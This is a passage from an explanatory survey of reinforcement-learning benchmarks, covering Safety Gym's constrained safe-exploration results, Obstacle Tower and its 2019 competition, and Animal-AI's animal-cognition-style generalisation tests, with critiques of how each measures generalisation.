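Safety Gym addresses safe exploration. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try something dangerous, which does no harm in a simulator but could injure someone in the real world. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected more training to move into the real world, because simulators cannot easily reproduce complicated things such as people's reactions. They wanted a standard way to measure how much harm an agent does during training as well as afterwards.

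The benchmark has three robots: Point, which can only turn and drive forwards or backwards; Car, which has two separately driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The three tasks for each robot are to reach a marked area, press the right button among several, and push a box into a marked area. As soon as the robot succeeds, a new target appears and the rest of the layout stays the same.

Every combination of robot and task comes in three difficulties. Difficulty 0 has no dangers and is meant for debugging a learning algorithm. Difficulty 1 has some dangers and difficulty 2 has many. There are 27 environments in total, and the 18 with dangers form the benchmark itself. The dangers include circles on the ground that the robot must not enter, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The robot detects objects with simulated lidar (a distance sensor), which gives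 a separate set of readings for each kind of object, so an agent does not have to learn to recognise a vase from a picture.

Each episode lasts 1,000 time steps. The agent earns reward for progress on its task and, separately, incurs a cost of 1 at every time step in which it does something unsafe. Its problem is to

maximise Jᵣ(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where Jᵣ(π) is the average return of policy π, J_c(π) is its average total cost per episode and d is a limit that people choose. Ray and colleagues set d to 25, so an agent may do something unsafe in 2.5% of time steps on average. This approach is called constrained reinforcement learning.

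It would be simpler to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If it is too small, the agent learns to accept the danger, and if it is too large, the agent may learn to do nothing. With a constraint, people state the level of safety they want and leave the algorithm to find the right penalty.

A limit on average cost is still a weak guarantee when layouts vary. An agent that incurs no cost on 90% of layouts and 250 on the other 10% has an average of 25, so it passes. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as a limit on the probability of a high cost, or on the average over the worst cases. In this example, the average over the worst tenth of layouts would be 250. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on expected (average) cost as the most widely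 adopted approach, and uses it too.

### What safe behaviour cost the agents

Ray and colleagues trained ordinary PPO, which knows nothing about the costs, and several algorithms that try to respect the limit. PPO-Lagrangian maximises

return − λ × (cost − 25).

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. It rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead calculates a new penalty at every update to find the best small change to the policy that keeps its cost within the limit.

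The table gives results at the end of training as a fraction of PPO's. Excess cost is the amount by which an agent's average cost exceeds 25, divided by the same amount for PPO. If PPO's cost were 125 and another agent's were 65, the other agent's excess cost would be 40/100 = 0.4.

| Environments | PPO-Lagrangian, return | PPO-Lagrangian, excess cost | CPO, return | CPO, excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
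| All 18 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Difficulty 1 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Difficulty 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Point robot | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Car robot | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| Doggo robot | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

PPO-Lagrangian stayed close to the limit but earned only a quarter of PPO's return. CPO earned most of PPO's return but exceeded the limit in nearly all the environments. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that satisfies the limit above any that does not, so by their rule PPO-Lagrangian did better. This surprised them because Achiam and colleagues' 2017 paper, which introduced CPO, had found the opposite.

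Safety Gym also measures the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of time steps. Like regret in bsuite, it counts the mistakes an agent makes while it learns. An agent that stayed exactly at the limit of 25 per 1,000 steps throughout training would have a cost rate of 0.025. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 25% of PPO's, and CPO's was 65% of PPO's.

Ray and colleagues trained only three agents per environment for each algorithm and tuned the settings by hand. The difference between PPO-Lagrangian and CPO is large and appears with all three robots, so it is probably real. Smaller differences are less certain, such as the one between PPO-Lagrangian, which earned 0.24 of PPO's return, and the Lagrangian version of TRPO (an older relative of PPO), which earned 0.33.

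### Does constant novelty force an agent to generalise?

Like CoinRun's designers, Ray and colleagues worried that an agent could succeed at Atari games and standard robot simulations with little or no generalisation. They thought generalisation was especially important for safety, since a robot may meet conditions that differ from those in its training. They therefore drew new positions for the objects at the start of each episode, from a continuous range with few restrictions. They acknowledge that they "do not explicitly partition our environment layouts into train and test sets", but add that their software would make this easy.

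Random layouts prevent the simplest kind of memorising, because a list of movements that suited one layout would be useless on the next. The Point and Car agents each trained for 10 million time steps, or 10,000 episodes, and saw a new layout in every episode. Doggo agents saw 100,000 layouts. As in the MNIST bandit, the agent has to act in each layout before it can learn from it. The average return and cost late in training are therefore fair estimates of how the agent would do on further layouts from the same distribution, and a separate test set would add little for that purpose.

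The number of layouts is a weaker guide to their variety. Moving one vase by a centimetre produces a new layout, so a continuous range contains infinitely many layouts even if they are all much alike. The differences between layouts matter if they require different behaviour. Within one Safety Gym environment, the robot, the physics and the kinds of danger never change, so an agent could come to rely on any of these without losing reward. CoinRun agents could likewise rely on the coin being at the right-hand end, however many levels they trained on.

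The score also can't show why an agent did badly. PPO-Lagrangian earned no return with the Doggo robot. PPO learned to walk with the same robot, so the body was not too hard to control, and Ray and colleagues concluded that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. That seems right, but an agent would get the same score if it could learn any particular layout and then failed to transfer its skill to others. Training some agents repeatedly on a small set of layouts would distinguish between these explanations.

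A better score on endless new layouts may also reflect faster learning rather than better generalisation, which is why Cobbe and colleagues compared methods on a fixed set of CoinRun levels. Researchers can train each agent until it has mastered a fixed set, then measure how much of its skill transfers to new levels. Rewarding fast learning makes sense in Safety Gym, because an agent that learns slowly makes more dangerous mistakes during training, but researchers cannot tell from the scores how much of an improvement comes from faster learning.

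### How to add a test set to Safety Gym

A researcher could measure the gap by training an agent on 500 layout seeds and testing it on another 500. A Point agent with 10,000 episodes would practise on each training layout about 20 times. The researcher would then freeze the agent and compare its return and cost on the two sets. The cost matters most, because an agent could average 22 on its training layouts, which is within the limit of 25, but 40 on new ones. A robot that has practised in only a few buildings could fail in this way, and Safety Gym's usual procedure would not reveal it.

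The same software lets users choose where each kind of object may appear, so they can set up an out-of-distribution test. For example, hazards could stay near the edges of the arena during training and appear in the middle during the test. An agent that had learned that the middle was safe would often enter hazards there.

Training an agent at difficulty 1 and testing it at difficulty 2 would be a fair test of generalisation in only one of Safety Gym's three tasks. In the button task, difficulty 2 has more dangers than difficulty 1 but of the same kinds, so the agent already knows what to avoid. In the task of reaching a marked area, the robot may hit a vase without penalty at difficulty 1, but hitting vases is unsafe at difficulty 2. The rule about hitting the pillar in the box-pushing task changes in the same way. A frozen agent could not know the new rule, so its failure would be little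 evidence of how well it generalises.

Ray and colleagues did suggest moving agents from difficulty 1 to difficulty 2, but to test how quickly they adapt to new safety requirements. They also proposed keeping the dangers the same and changing the task. In that case, an agent might forget how to be safe while it learns the new task.

### Later safety benchmarks

Most successors to Safety Gym have extended its tasks or made them faster to run. The best known is *Safety-Gymnasium*, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced as a unified benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. Tomilin and colleagues credit it and Safety Gym with giving the field a common set of tasks, though researchers sometimes change those tasks. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which tests agents that plan with a learned model of the world, rearranges the cameras and alters the state description the agent receives.

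CRAX, released in June 2026, runs similar tasks on graphics processors and trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues used the extra speed to train each agent for 500 million time steps, 50 times as long as Safety Gym's Point and Car agents, and to repeat most experiments with ten training seeds instead of three. Their margins of error shrank quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. None of the seven safe-learning methods they compared was best on every task.

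CRAX also shows how averaging can weaken a safety requirement. Formally, the requirement is that expected cost stays within the limit from every starting state. In the experiments, Tomilin and colleagues average the cost over 128 episodes and compare it with a limit of 25, so a policy could pass even if its expected cost exceeds the limit from some starting states. Their main comparison scores agents on the training tasks, but separate experiments test whether safe behaviour transfers.

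*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for comparing reinforcement learning with traditional control engineering, allows a different kind of change. It can disturb a robot's controls, add errors to its measurements or alter properties such as its mass, and can repeat the same disturbance for every method. These changes are closer to the tests of Packer and colleagues than to a new layout, so a robot that copes with them might still run into a vase in an unfamiliar place.

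## Can one game test vision, control and planning on unseen levels at once? (Obstacle Tower)

bsuite gives each ability its own small task, so that a low score points to a particular weakness. Obstacle Tower, a video game that the games-software company Unity Technologies released in February 2019, takes the opposite approach. An agent climbs a three-dimensional tower where it has to recognise objects, time its jumps and find keys for locked doors, and its score is simply the number of floors it completes. Unlike bsuite and Safety Gym, the benchmark also has a separate set of test towers. In the first experiments the best agent completed about 3 floors of a new tower and people completed about 15. Later results suggest that much of this difference had little to do with generalisation.

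### A tower built by rules

Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues presented their game in *Obstacle Tower* (2019). Two of them had also worked on the level generators for GVG-AI. A tower has up to 100 floors, and the agent starts on floor 0 and can only go up. A single episode covers all the floors and ends when the agent touches a hazard such as a pit or an enemy, runs out of time or reaches the top. Completing a floor or collecting an orb adds time, but fetching an orb may take more time than it adds.

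The agent sees a colour picture of its character and surroundings, and receives the number of keys it holds and the time left. It can move forwards or backwards, move left or right, turn the camera and jump, in any combination, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 actions. The sparse reward is 1 point for each completed floor. The dense reward adds 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key.

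One seed determines a whole tower, so a tower here corresponds to a level in CoinRun. The generator makes each floor in four stages:

1. **Appearance.** It picks one of five visual themes (Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern or Future), which sets the textures and shapes, and then the direction, strength and colour of the light.
2. **Mission graph.** It works out what the player must do to finish the floor, and in what order.
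3. **Room grid.** It arranges the steps of the mission as rooms on a two-dimensional grid.
4. **Room contents.** It fills each room from a template, a grid of between 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 characters. A character may stand for a particular object or for a category from which the generator draws one at random.

The second stage uses a graph grammar, a set of rules for replacing one piece of a network with a larger piece. Each room in the graph has an access level, the number of locked doors the player must open to get there. A simplified example shows how a mission with a key and a door can grow:

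```
1.  start(0) ------ exit(0)

2.  start(0) --[locked door]-- exit(1)
       |
     key(0)

3.  start(0) --[locked door]-- exit(1)
       |
    puzzle(0) ------ key(0)
```

The graph begins with a start and an exit. One rule locks the way to the exit, which raises the exit's access level to 1, and adds a key in a level 0 room so that the key can't end up behind its own door. Another rule then puts a puzzle room in front of the key, so the player must solve the puzzle, take the key and return to the door. Higher floors use different sequences of rules, which produce longer missions, and the generator may apply some rules several times.

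### Three kinds of test

Juliani and colleagues proposed three test conditions. For no generalisation, researchers test an agent on one fixed tower. For weak generalisation, they train it on 100 seeds and test it on five new ones, with five attempts at each. Strong generalisation also requires a visual theme absent from training. In the experiments, agents trained on the Ancient and Moorish themes and were tested on Industrial. The weak condition tests generalisation within the training distribution. The strong condition goes outside that distribution only in how the tower looks, because keys, doors and puzzles work as before.

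The researchers trained PPO and Rainbow for 20 million time steps, either on one tower ("fixed") or on 100 ("varied"). They used the usual Atari settings and chose the dense reward because agents learned very little from the sparse one. Fifteen Unity employees also played, after five minutes of practice. Both the agents and the people played version 1.0 of the game, which had 25 floors. The table gives the average number of floors completed.

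| Player | Fixed tower (no generalisation) | New towers (weak) | New towers and new theme (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |
| Rainbow, varied | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Rainbow, fixed | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| PPO, fixed | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, varied | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The agents that trained on one tower overfitted badly. Rainbow completed seven floors of the tower it trained on and one floor of a new one. Training on 100 towers helped Rainbow a good deal on new towers, but the PPO agent trained this way hardly learned to climb at all. It has the smallest drop between the first two columns, 0.2 floors, because it scored low in both.

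The human scores aren't quite comparable with the agents'. People kept learning during the test, and those in the weak condition improved from 12.3 floors in practice to 15.6 on towers they hadn't seen. Human players also knew what a key is for before they started. In the strong condition, their average fell from 12 floors in practice to 9.3 in the test, which Juliani and colleagues attribute to the new theme. That is plausible, but the practice scores had a standard deviation of 6.8 floors and there were only 15 testers across all three conditions.

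### The locked doors on floor 5

Locked doors first appear on floor 5. An agent that completes floors 0 to 4 but can't open a locked door scores exactly 5, and Rainbow's varied agent averaged 4.8 on the fixed tower. It never reached floors 6 to 24, so its ability on those floors did not affect its score.

A calculation shows how much such a barrier can hide. Suppose an agent completes each floor with probability p, and always fails at the locked doors. Its average score is

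p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵.

The average is 3.7 with p = 0.9 and 4.9 with p = 0.99. The second agent fails a tenth as often on each floor but gains only just over one point. If the first agent learned to open doors and got no better at anything else, its average on a 25-floor tower would be 8.4.

At least three weaknesses could stop an agent at a locked door. Juliani and colleagues suggested a lack of memory, since neither agent could remember which doors it had already found locked. Poor exploration would have the same effect, because an agent that never happens to carry a key to a door can't learn that this is worth doing. Or the agent might have learned to open doors in its training towers but failed to recognise the same situation in new ones. All three would lower the same score, though only the last is a failure of generalisation.

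The first column of the table helps to separate them. The Rainbow agent trained on varied towers got stuck at about the same place on the fixed tower, so it probably had no door-opening skill to transfer. The Rainbow agent trained on one tower got past floor 5 there, but Juliani and colleagues thought it had memorised the way to the key and the door.

### Opening the doors with more practice

Joe Booth, a video game developer who entered a competition based on the benchmark, got much better results with PPO. He trained an agent for 200 million time steps, ten times as long as Juliani and colleagues had, on his home desktop computer (*PPO Dash*, Booth, 2019). He cut the 54 actions to 8, changed the reward and the learning settings, and added a memory. The agent completed an average of 10.0 floors on towers it had not trained on, compared with 0.8 for PPO in the original experiments.

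The memory made little difference. An earlier version of the agent without one completed 9.2 floors, so it was regularly getting through the locked doors. It did receive the number of keys it was holding, so it didn't need to remember whether it had picked one up. Exploration bonuses don't seem to have been decisive either. *I Placed 4th in my First AI Competition* (Booth, 2019) describes an early entry that scored 9.4 using code with a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus had no noticeable effect on performance, and Booth had to reduce it before the agent could learn the game.

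Booth tested which of his changes had helped by adding them to ordinary PPO one at a time and training three agents with each for 10 million time steps.

| Change to PPO | Average floor reached |
|---|---|
| None | 1.21 |
| 8 actions instead of 54 | 4.49 |
| New learning settings | 1.94 |
| Fewer past pictures as input | 1.24 |
| Memory | 1.11 |

Only the smaller set of actions made a clear difference. It nearly quadrupled the result by leaving the agent fewer useless combinations of buttons to try, without giving it any new information about towers. Booth suspected that 10 million time steps were too few for the other changes to help. Testing this would have been slow, because the game ran at only 70 to 100 time steps per second in speed tests by Juliani and colleagues, and Booth's short experiments had already taken more than 250 hours.

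His full agent completed ten floors, numbered 0 to 9, on every validation tower. It never finished floor 10, where the player has to push a block onto a target to open the way.

### The Obstacle Tower Challenge

Unity ran the competition in two rounds between February and July 2019. Contestants could train their agents on 100 public towers, and the organisers tested them on five private ones. According to Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge round 2 begins today*, the first round drew more than 2,000 entries from over 350 teams, and teams had to average five floors on unseen towers to advance. The second round used a new version of the game with 100 floors, two more themes, and new puzzles and enemies.

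Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release* (2019) gives the final scores and describes how each team trained its agent.

| Entry | Average floors on five new towers | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Nichol | 19.4 | Imitation of human play, then modified PPO |
| Compscience.org | 16.0 | PPO with fewer actions and extra rewards |
| Songbin Choi | 13.2 | PPO with memory and recorded human play |
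| Joe Booth | 10.8 | PPO with memory and recorded human play |
| Doug Meng | 10.0 | Modified IMPALA |
| UEFDL | 10.0 | A2C with memory, one model for floors 0–4 and another for 5–9 |

The block puzzle clearly limited these results. Two of the six entries stopped at exactly ten floors, and a third got barely further. UEFDL, a team from the University of Eastern Finland, trained models for higher floors but left them out because they never learned to solve the puzzle.

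According to Unity, Nichol, who had earlier led the work on the Sonic benchmark, trained his agent in three steps. He first trained a network to recognise objects such as boxes and doors, and gave the agent a simple memory by feeding it the objects recognised in the past 50 time steps. He then trained the agent to copy recordings of human play, a method called behavioural cloning. Finally, he improved the agent with a version of PPO that he named "prierarchy".

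Nichol replaced PPO's usual entropy bonus, which encourages varied actions, with a penalty for moving away from the policy copied from people. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a common form, for a policy π and a copied policy π₀, it is

KL(π, π₀) = sum over actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

If π₀ chose all N actions with equal probability, this would equal log N minus the entropy of π, so the penalty would have the same effect as the ordinary entropy bonus. The ordinary bonus can therefore be seen as pulling the policy towards random button presses, and Nichol's version as pulling it towards what a person might do. Random button presses will hardly ever push a block across a room and onto a target, but a policy that resembles human play will do it now and then, and PPO can learn from those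 successes.

Recorded human play was less effective without this change. Booth mixed recordings of floor 10 into his agent's training, and the agent learned to solve the block puzzle some of the time. But it would master the puzzle in some towers and then forget it while learning others. When he removed the recordings, it slowly lost the skill altogether. Across his submissions, his agents got past floor 10 on each of the five test towers at least once, but never on all five in the same run. Based on Nichol's write-up, Booth thought both agents had reached a similar plateau before Nichol introduced the KL penalty.

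Booth also questioned whether the puzzle was an exploration problem. Human players already know from other games and films that crates can move and that switches open doors, but an agent has to discover both facts and then connect them.

Small differences between the scores mean little, because five towers are a very small test set. In a post on the competition's forum, Nichol complained that one of his test episodes had ended on floor 2 after 649 time steps, although he believed nothing on that floor could kill an agent before its time ran out. If an agent that normally completes 19 floors stops at floor 2 on one tower out of five, its average falls by 17/5 = 3.4 floors, which equals the margin between first and second place.

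It is also hard to compare the winner with people. Nichol's 19.4 floors are more than the 15 or so that Unity's employees managed, but the employees played the earlier, shorter version of the game after five minutes of practice. A later version of *Unity: A General Platform for Intelligent Agents* (2018) reports that expert players reach about 50 floors. Choi, who played a lot to record his demonstrations, got to around floor 30 and noted that his agent could not match him.

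### Climbing without human demonstrations

In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, Pleines and colleagues (2020) trained an agent from scratch, using a network with no memory, and reported that it performed competitively without human demonstrations. They wrote that the top six entries in the competition had all used them. Unity's descriptions clearly support this for Nichol, Choi and Booth, but mention no demonstrations for Meng and only an experiment with recorded play for UEFDL. Booth's agent had completed ten floors in the first round, before he added recordings, so demonstrations were evidently not needed to get that far.

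Reaching the higher floors did not require demonstrations either. In *PyTorchRL*, Bou and De Fabritiis (2020) used Obstacle Tower to show what their software for large-scale training could do. De Fabritiis had led the Compscience.org team in the competition. The paper's PPO agent trained on 100 towers for about 11 days and averaged 23.6 floors on five new towers, four floors more than Nichol's agent.

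*Unity 3D Obstacle Tower Environment*, a page in PyTorchRL's documentation, lists their changes, which do not include human play. The agent had a memory and only six actions. It received an extra point for picking up a key, 1.5 points for putting a box on its target, and tiny rewards for noticing a box or finding where it should go. The box rewards lead the agent through the block puzzle one step at a time, so human knowledge still entered the training, but through the reward.

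Each training episode also began on a random floor, from floor 0 to the highest one reached in the previous episode. This removes much of the bottleneck during training, because an agent that has reached floor 12 can practise there without climbing to it again. Booth had tried starting his agent on floor 10, which seemed to make the results worse. This may be because he used only that floor, but he had little time left to investigate.

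The record score is slightly inflated because Bou and De Fabritiis saved many versions of the agent during training, tested them on the same five towers and reported the highest average. With so few towers, the highest average is partly due to luck. They also reported that the agent stayed consistently above 19.4, so the improvement on Nichol's score is probably real, though smaller than four floors.

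### Was generalisation the obstacle?

Most of the changes that raised scores would have helped even an agent trained and tested on the same towers. Fewer actions, extra rewards, human demonstrations and a choice of starting floors all make a skill easier to learn. In Unity's descriptions of the top six entries, only Choi's included measures against overfitting (dropout and mirrored images). He still suspected that his agent had overfitted, but he had trained on all 100 towers and kept none back to check. The competition published only test scores, so the winners' generalisation gaps can't be calculated from its results.

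Even a measured gap would need careful interpretation, because the floor count exaggerates small weaknesses. Suppose again that an agent completes each floor with the same probability, and always fails on floor 10. If that probability is 97% in its training towers and 90% in new ones, its average score falls by nearly a third, from 8.5 floors to 5.9.

New visual themes were a much more serious problem. In the experiments by Juliani and colleagues, Rainbow's varied agent dropped from 3.4 floors to 0.8 when the theme changed, and none of the other agents averaged even one floor. Locked doors and the block puzzle can't explain Rainbow's drop, because the agent was failing on the first floors, which it could complete when the theme was familiar. So this test does measure generalisation cleanly, and the result is very poor. Booth had the same problem when the second round added themes, and could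 match his earlier score only after training on all of them.

The competition did not test agents on new themes. Unity left them out because its own baseline agents had "performed catastrophically" on them, although it thought strong generalisation might be the better measure of progress. Even the strong condition changes only the tower's appearance. Unity published the game's source code in August 2019, so researchers could also build a test that keeps the appearance familiar and adds a kind of puzzle the agent has never seen.

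## Can an agent pass kinds of test it has never met? (Animal-AI)

The test towers in Obstacle Tower held the same kinds of puzzle as the training towers. Animal-AI, described in September 2019, is harder to prepare for. It has 300 tests, most adapted from laboratory experiments on animals, and the developers who entered its first competition did not know what the tests were. The best agents fetched food in plain sight but failed most tests that required tracking hidden food or using an object as a tool. Developers could train their agents on anything they liked, so it is hard to tell how much of a success was due to the agent and how much to its developer's guesses about the tests.

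### A laboratory for artificial animals

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes a fenced arena 40 units wide with simulated gravity, friction and collisions. The agent is a ball one unit wide that can roll forwards or backwards and turn 6 degrees at a time. It receives a camera view of the arena and its own speed.

Food comes as coloured spheres. Green food ends the episode, while yellow food adds reward and usually lets the episode continue. Red spheres and red patches of floor subtract reward and end the episode. Experimenters build everything else from ramps, tunnels, opaque and transparent walls, and boxes and blocks that the agent can push. They can also turn off the lights, which makes the camera picture black.

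In an episode of T time steps, the agent loses 1/T of a point at every step. If it finds nothing, it finishes with −1. If it takes a piece of green food worth 1 point halfway through, it finishes with 0.5. The agent passes a test if its final reward is above a threshold, which is usually high enough that it must collect all the food it can get.

### How psychologists test for one skill

Comparative psychologists often train an animal to take food from an apparatus. The animal may have worked out how the apparatus works or only be repeating a pattern it learned by trial and error, Matthew Crosby, one of Animal-AI's designers, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Animal AI Olympics Tests AI on Intelligence Tasks for Crows and Chimps*. To tell these apart, according to Beyret and colleagues, psychologists make sure that the animal already has the basic abilities the task requires, that success also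 requires the skill they want to study, and that the animal can't succeed any other way.

In the detour test, for example, the experimenter puts food inside a transparent tube that lies sideways in front of the animal, with its open ends facing left and right. The animal can see the food straight ahead but has to move away from it to reach an open end.

An agent that can't recognise food or steer towards it would fail this test for reasons unrelated to detours, so it first needs to pass simpler tests with food in an open arena. The test must also be impossible to pass by heading straight for the food. A hand-coded program that did this passed none of the detour tests in the competition. An agent that always turns left at a wall might pass one version by luck, so the experimenter varies the barrier and the starting position.

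For this test to be fair, training has to give agents basic knowledge that animals already have. A crow, for example, knows that it can't fly through a solid object. Beyret and colleagues therefore let agents practise with all the objects in a "playground". An agent can learn what these objects do by bumping into transparent walls and rolling through tunnels. But if it practised with food in sideways tubes, it would learn the solution, and passing would then be weak evidence that it can work out a detour. For the same reason, psychologists often record only an animal's first attempt in a new apparatus.

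### New mazes and new kinds of maze

Most of the earlier benchmarks drew training and test levels from one distribution. Beyret and colleagues used mazes to show how little we can learn from a good score on such a test. They trained one set of PPO agents on randomised mazes of 2 by 2 rooms, and another on arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls but no mazes. They then picked the best agent from each set and tested it on four kinds of maze.

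| Test maze | Success after training on 2-by-2 mazes | Success after training on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 99% | 64% |
| 3 by 3 | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled | 55% | 53% |
| Circular | 41% | 39% |

A conventional benchmark would report the 99% and might conclude that the first agent could navigate mazes. It failed most of the circular ones.

Beyret and colleagues emphasise that the second agent's success rate dropped by only 25 percentage points, compared with 58 for the first. But the second agent did no better than the first on any kind of maze. Its drop was smaller mainly because it started from a lower score, and the generalisation gap has the same weakness as a measure. With one selected agent per training set, the experiment also can't show which kind of training generally transfers better.

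### Secret tests and unrestricted training

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Animal-AI Olympics, which ran for several months in 2019. The sixty teams had the full environment and could build any training arenas they wanted, but they received only limited information about the tests. They knew that the tests would use only objects available in training, and when they submitted an agent, they found out how many tests it had passed.

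Each team had to enter a single agent for all the tests, whereas Atari researchers usually train a new agent for each game. The agent therefore had to use one set of network weights to handle mazes, falling food and darkness. Like bsuite, Animal-AI sorts its tests by ability, but even its simplest tests require the agent to interpret a camera image and move around.

The 300 tests fall into ten categories: food retrieval, preferences, obstacles, avoidance, spatial reasoning, robustness to changes in appearance, internal models (which the agent needs when the lights go out), object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning. Each test has three slightly different variants, which makes 900 in all.

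Crosby and colleagues regrouped the tests into 12 types for their analysis. The table compares the hand-coded program with the entries that beat its total score. The program adds up the colours on the left and right of the picture and uses the totals to steer towards food and away from danger.

| Type of test | What the agent has to do | Program | Average entry | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
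| Y-mazes | Choose between two visible arms | 73% | 76% | 88% |
| Introductory | Deal with one kind of object at a time | 57% | 61% | 76% |
| Internal models | Carry on when the lights go out | 29% | 41% | 58% |
| Weak generalisation | Cope with new colours or odd surroundings | 27% | 35% | 54% |
| Radial mazes | Collect food from several arms | 7% | 31% | 52% |
| Numerosity | Choose the larger amount of food | 41% | 41% | 50% |
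| Delayed gratification | Wait for a better reward | 32% | 29% | 50% |
| Support and gravity | Predict where food will end up | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Detours | Go round a barrier to reach food | 0% | 18% | 31% |
| Spatial elimination | Infer where unseen food must be | 0% | 14% | 26% |
| Object permanence | Find food that has gone out of sight | 0% | 8% | 26% |
| Tool use | Move objects to get at food | 1% | 3% | 10% |

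The program passed about 28% of all tests when its results are weighted by the number of tests of each type. An agent with the best score in every row would pass about 49%, so no entry can have done better than that.

The winner, Denys Makoviichuk, used PPO and a network with memory. Makoviichuk built training arenas, trained an agent, watched how it behaved on a private set of tests, changed the arenas or rewards to correct its mistakes, and repeated the process. One change was a small reward for moving upwards, which made the agent seek out ramps.

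The program's results help show which tests measure what they are meant to. Entries clearly beat it on detours and radial mazes, so they had learned more than to head for food. But on numerosity, the average entry did no better than the program, which cannot count. More food usually covers more of the picture, so an agent can often choose the larger amount without counting, by comparing areas of colour. A careful animal experiment would try to prevent this.

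The average entry did worse than the program on the support and gravity tests. Recordings showed that many agents ignored food in the top half of their view. Crosby and colleagues thought these agents had trained mainly with food on the ground and had not learned that food higher up was worth having. This is a clear failure to generalise, but it has little to do with understanding gravity.

Crosby and colleagues also used the standard deviation of each agent's scores across categories to judge whether it was a generalist or a specialist. The standard deviation would be 0 for an agent that did equally well in every category, and √(m(1 − m)) for an agent with an average score of m that passed every test in some categories and none in the others (0.49 for m = 0.4). Only the top two entries, Makoviichuk's Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, counted as generalists when judged against a reference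 line between these extremes.

### Children in the same arena

Beyret and colleagues had put human performance at close to 100%. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) checked whether people found the tests easy by turning 40 of them, four chosen at random from each of the ten categories, into an online game. It compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 competition agents, leaving out children and agents that had failed the simplest tests.

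The children earned 61% of the available points on average and the agents 34%. The children did significantly better in eight of the ten categories, and the exceptions were food retrieval and preferences. The agents Trrrrr and ironbar each earned 49%, a higher score than about a fifth of the children got. The children's average was slightly below the average pass mark, so the tests were harder for people than Beyret and colleagues had assumed. But every test was possible, because at least six children passed each one.

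The children had twice as much time per test as the agents, because they needed longer to react. Unlike the agents, they could also learn from one test to the next. The agents received their speed as numbers, while the children had to read it from a display. This may be why the top two agents beat the average child on some tests with the lights out. The children's results were related to their experience of video games but not clearly to their age, so the game partly measured skill with the controls.

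Comparing similar tests gives better evidence about what the agents had learned. In two tests, the agent had to get round a Y-shaped fence. Trrrrr passed when the food was inside the Y, but failed when it started inside and the food was at the point. In a pair of delayed-gratification tests, Ironbar passed when the lights stayed on and failed when they went out, while Trrrrr did the reverse. Someone who had seen only one of these two tests could have credited the agent that passed it with self-control.

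*Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, recommends varied tasks because researchers who use only one may mistake a narrow skill for a general ability, or miss a real ability because the task doesn't suit the system. The paper also notes that psychologists still disagree about whether such tasks measure the same ability in different species. That doubt applies even more to the Animal-AI agent, which is a rolling ball with a camera.

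### The agent's generalisation or the developer's?

Suppose one team trains PPO on its own arenas and another trains Rainbow on different ones. If the PPO agent passes more tests, the reason may be its algorithm or its training arenas. Beyret and colleagues raised this problem and accepted that the competition compared combinations of algorithm and training.

Whether a test is out-of-distribution depends on what the agent trained on, and in this competition every team chose its own training distribution. A developer who guessed that the tests would include detours could build a hundred detours and train an agent on them. The agent would then need only the within-distribution generalisation that CoinRun measures, because the developer would already have anticipated the kind of test. Keeping the tests secret makes such guesses harder, but developers can still guess from published accounts of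 classic animal experiments.

Beyret and colleagues defended free training by arguing that nobody yet knew which experiences teach transferable skills, so finding out was part of the challenge. They added that psychologists face a similar problem with animals and deal with it by taking each animal's history into account. Researchers should therefore disclose how they trained their agents. But the competition did not require entrants to submit their training arenas, which Voudouris and colleagues gave as a reason they could conclude little about the agents. The developers of Trrrrr and ironbar have since published their code.

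Later results suggest that the developer's contribution was large. In a paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) trained two algorithms, PPO and Dreamer-v3, on the same sequence of arenas. Dreamer-v3 learns a model of its world and uses it to predict the results of its actions. The training arenas included one variant of each of the 300 tests, and the agents were then tested on all 900 variants. So they had already trained on a third of the test arenas, and the rest were close variants of those.

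Despite this advantage, Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition, two places above a hand-coded agent. PPO would have come 61st, just below a random agent. Trrrrr and ironbar both used customised versions of PPO and trained without access to the tests. Ironbar trained for 20 million time steps and the later PPO agent for 25 million, so the amount of training does not explain ironbar's lead. The difference must come from what the developers added, such as their training arenas, changes to the network and extra rewards, although nobody has tested these separately.

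Not all of the developers' ideas helped. Trrrrr had received extra reward for climbing, but it failed two ramp tests that Ironbar passed.

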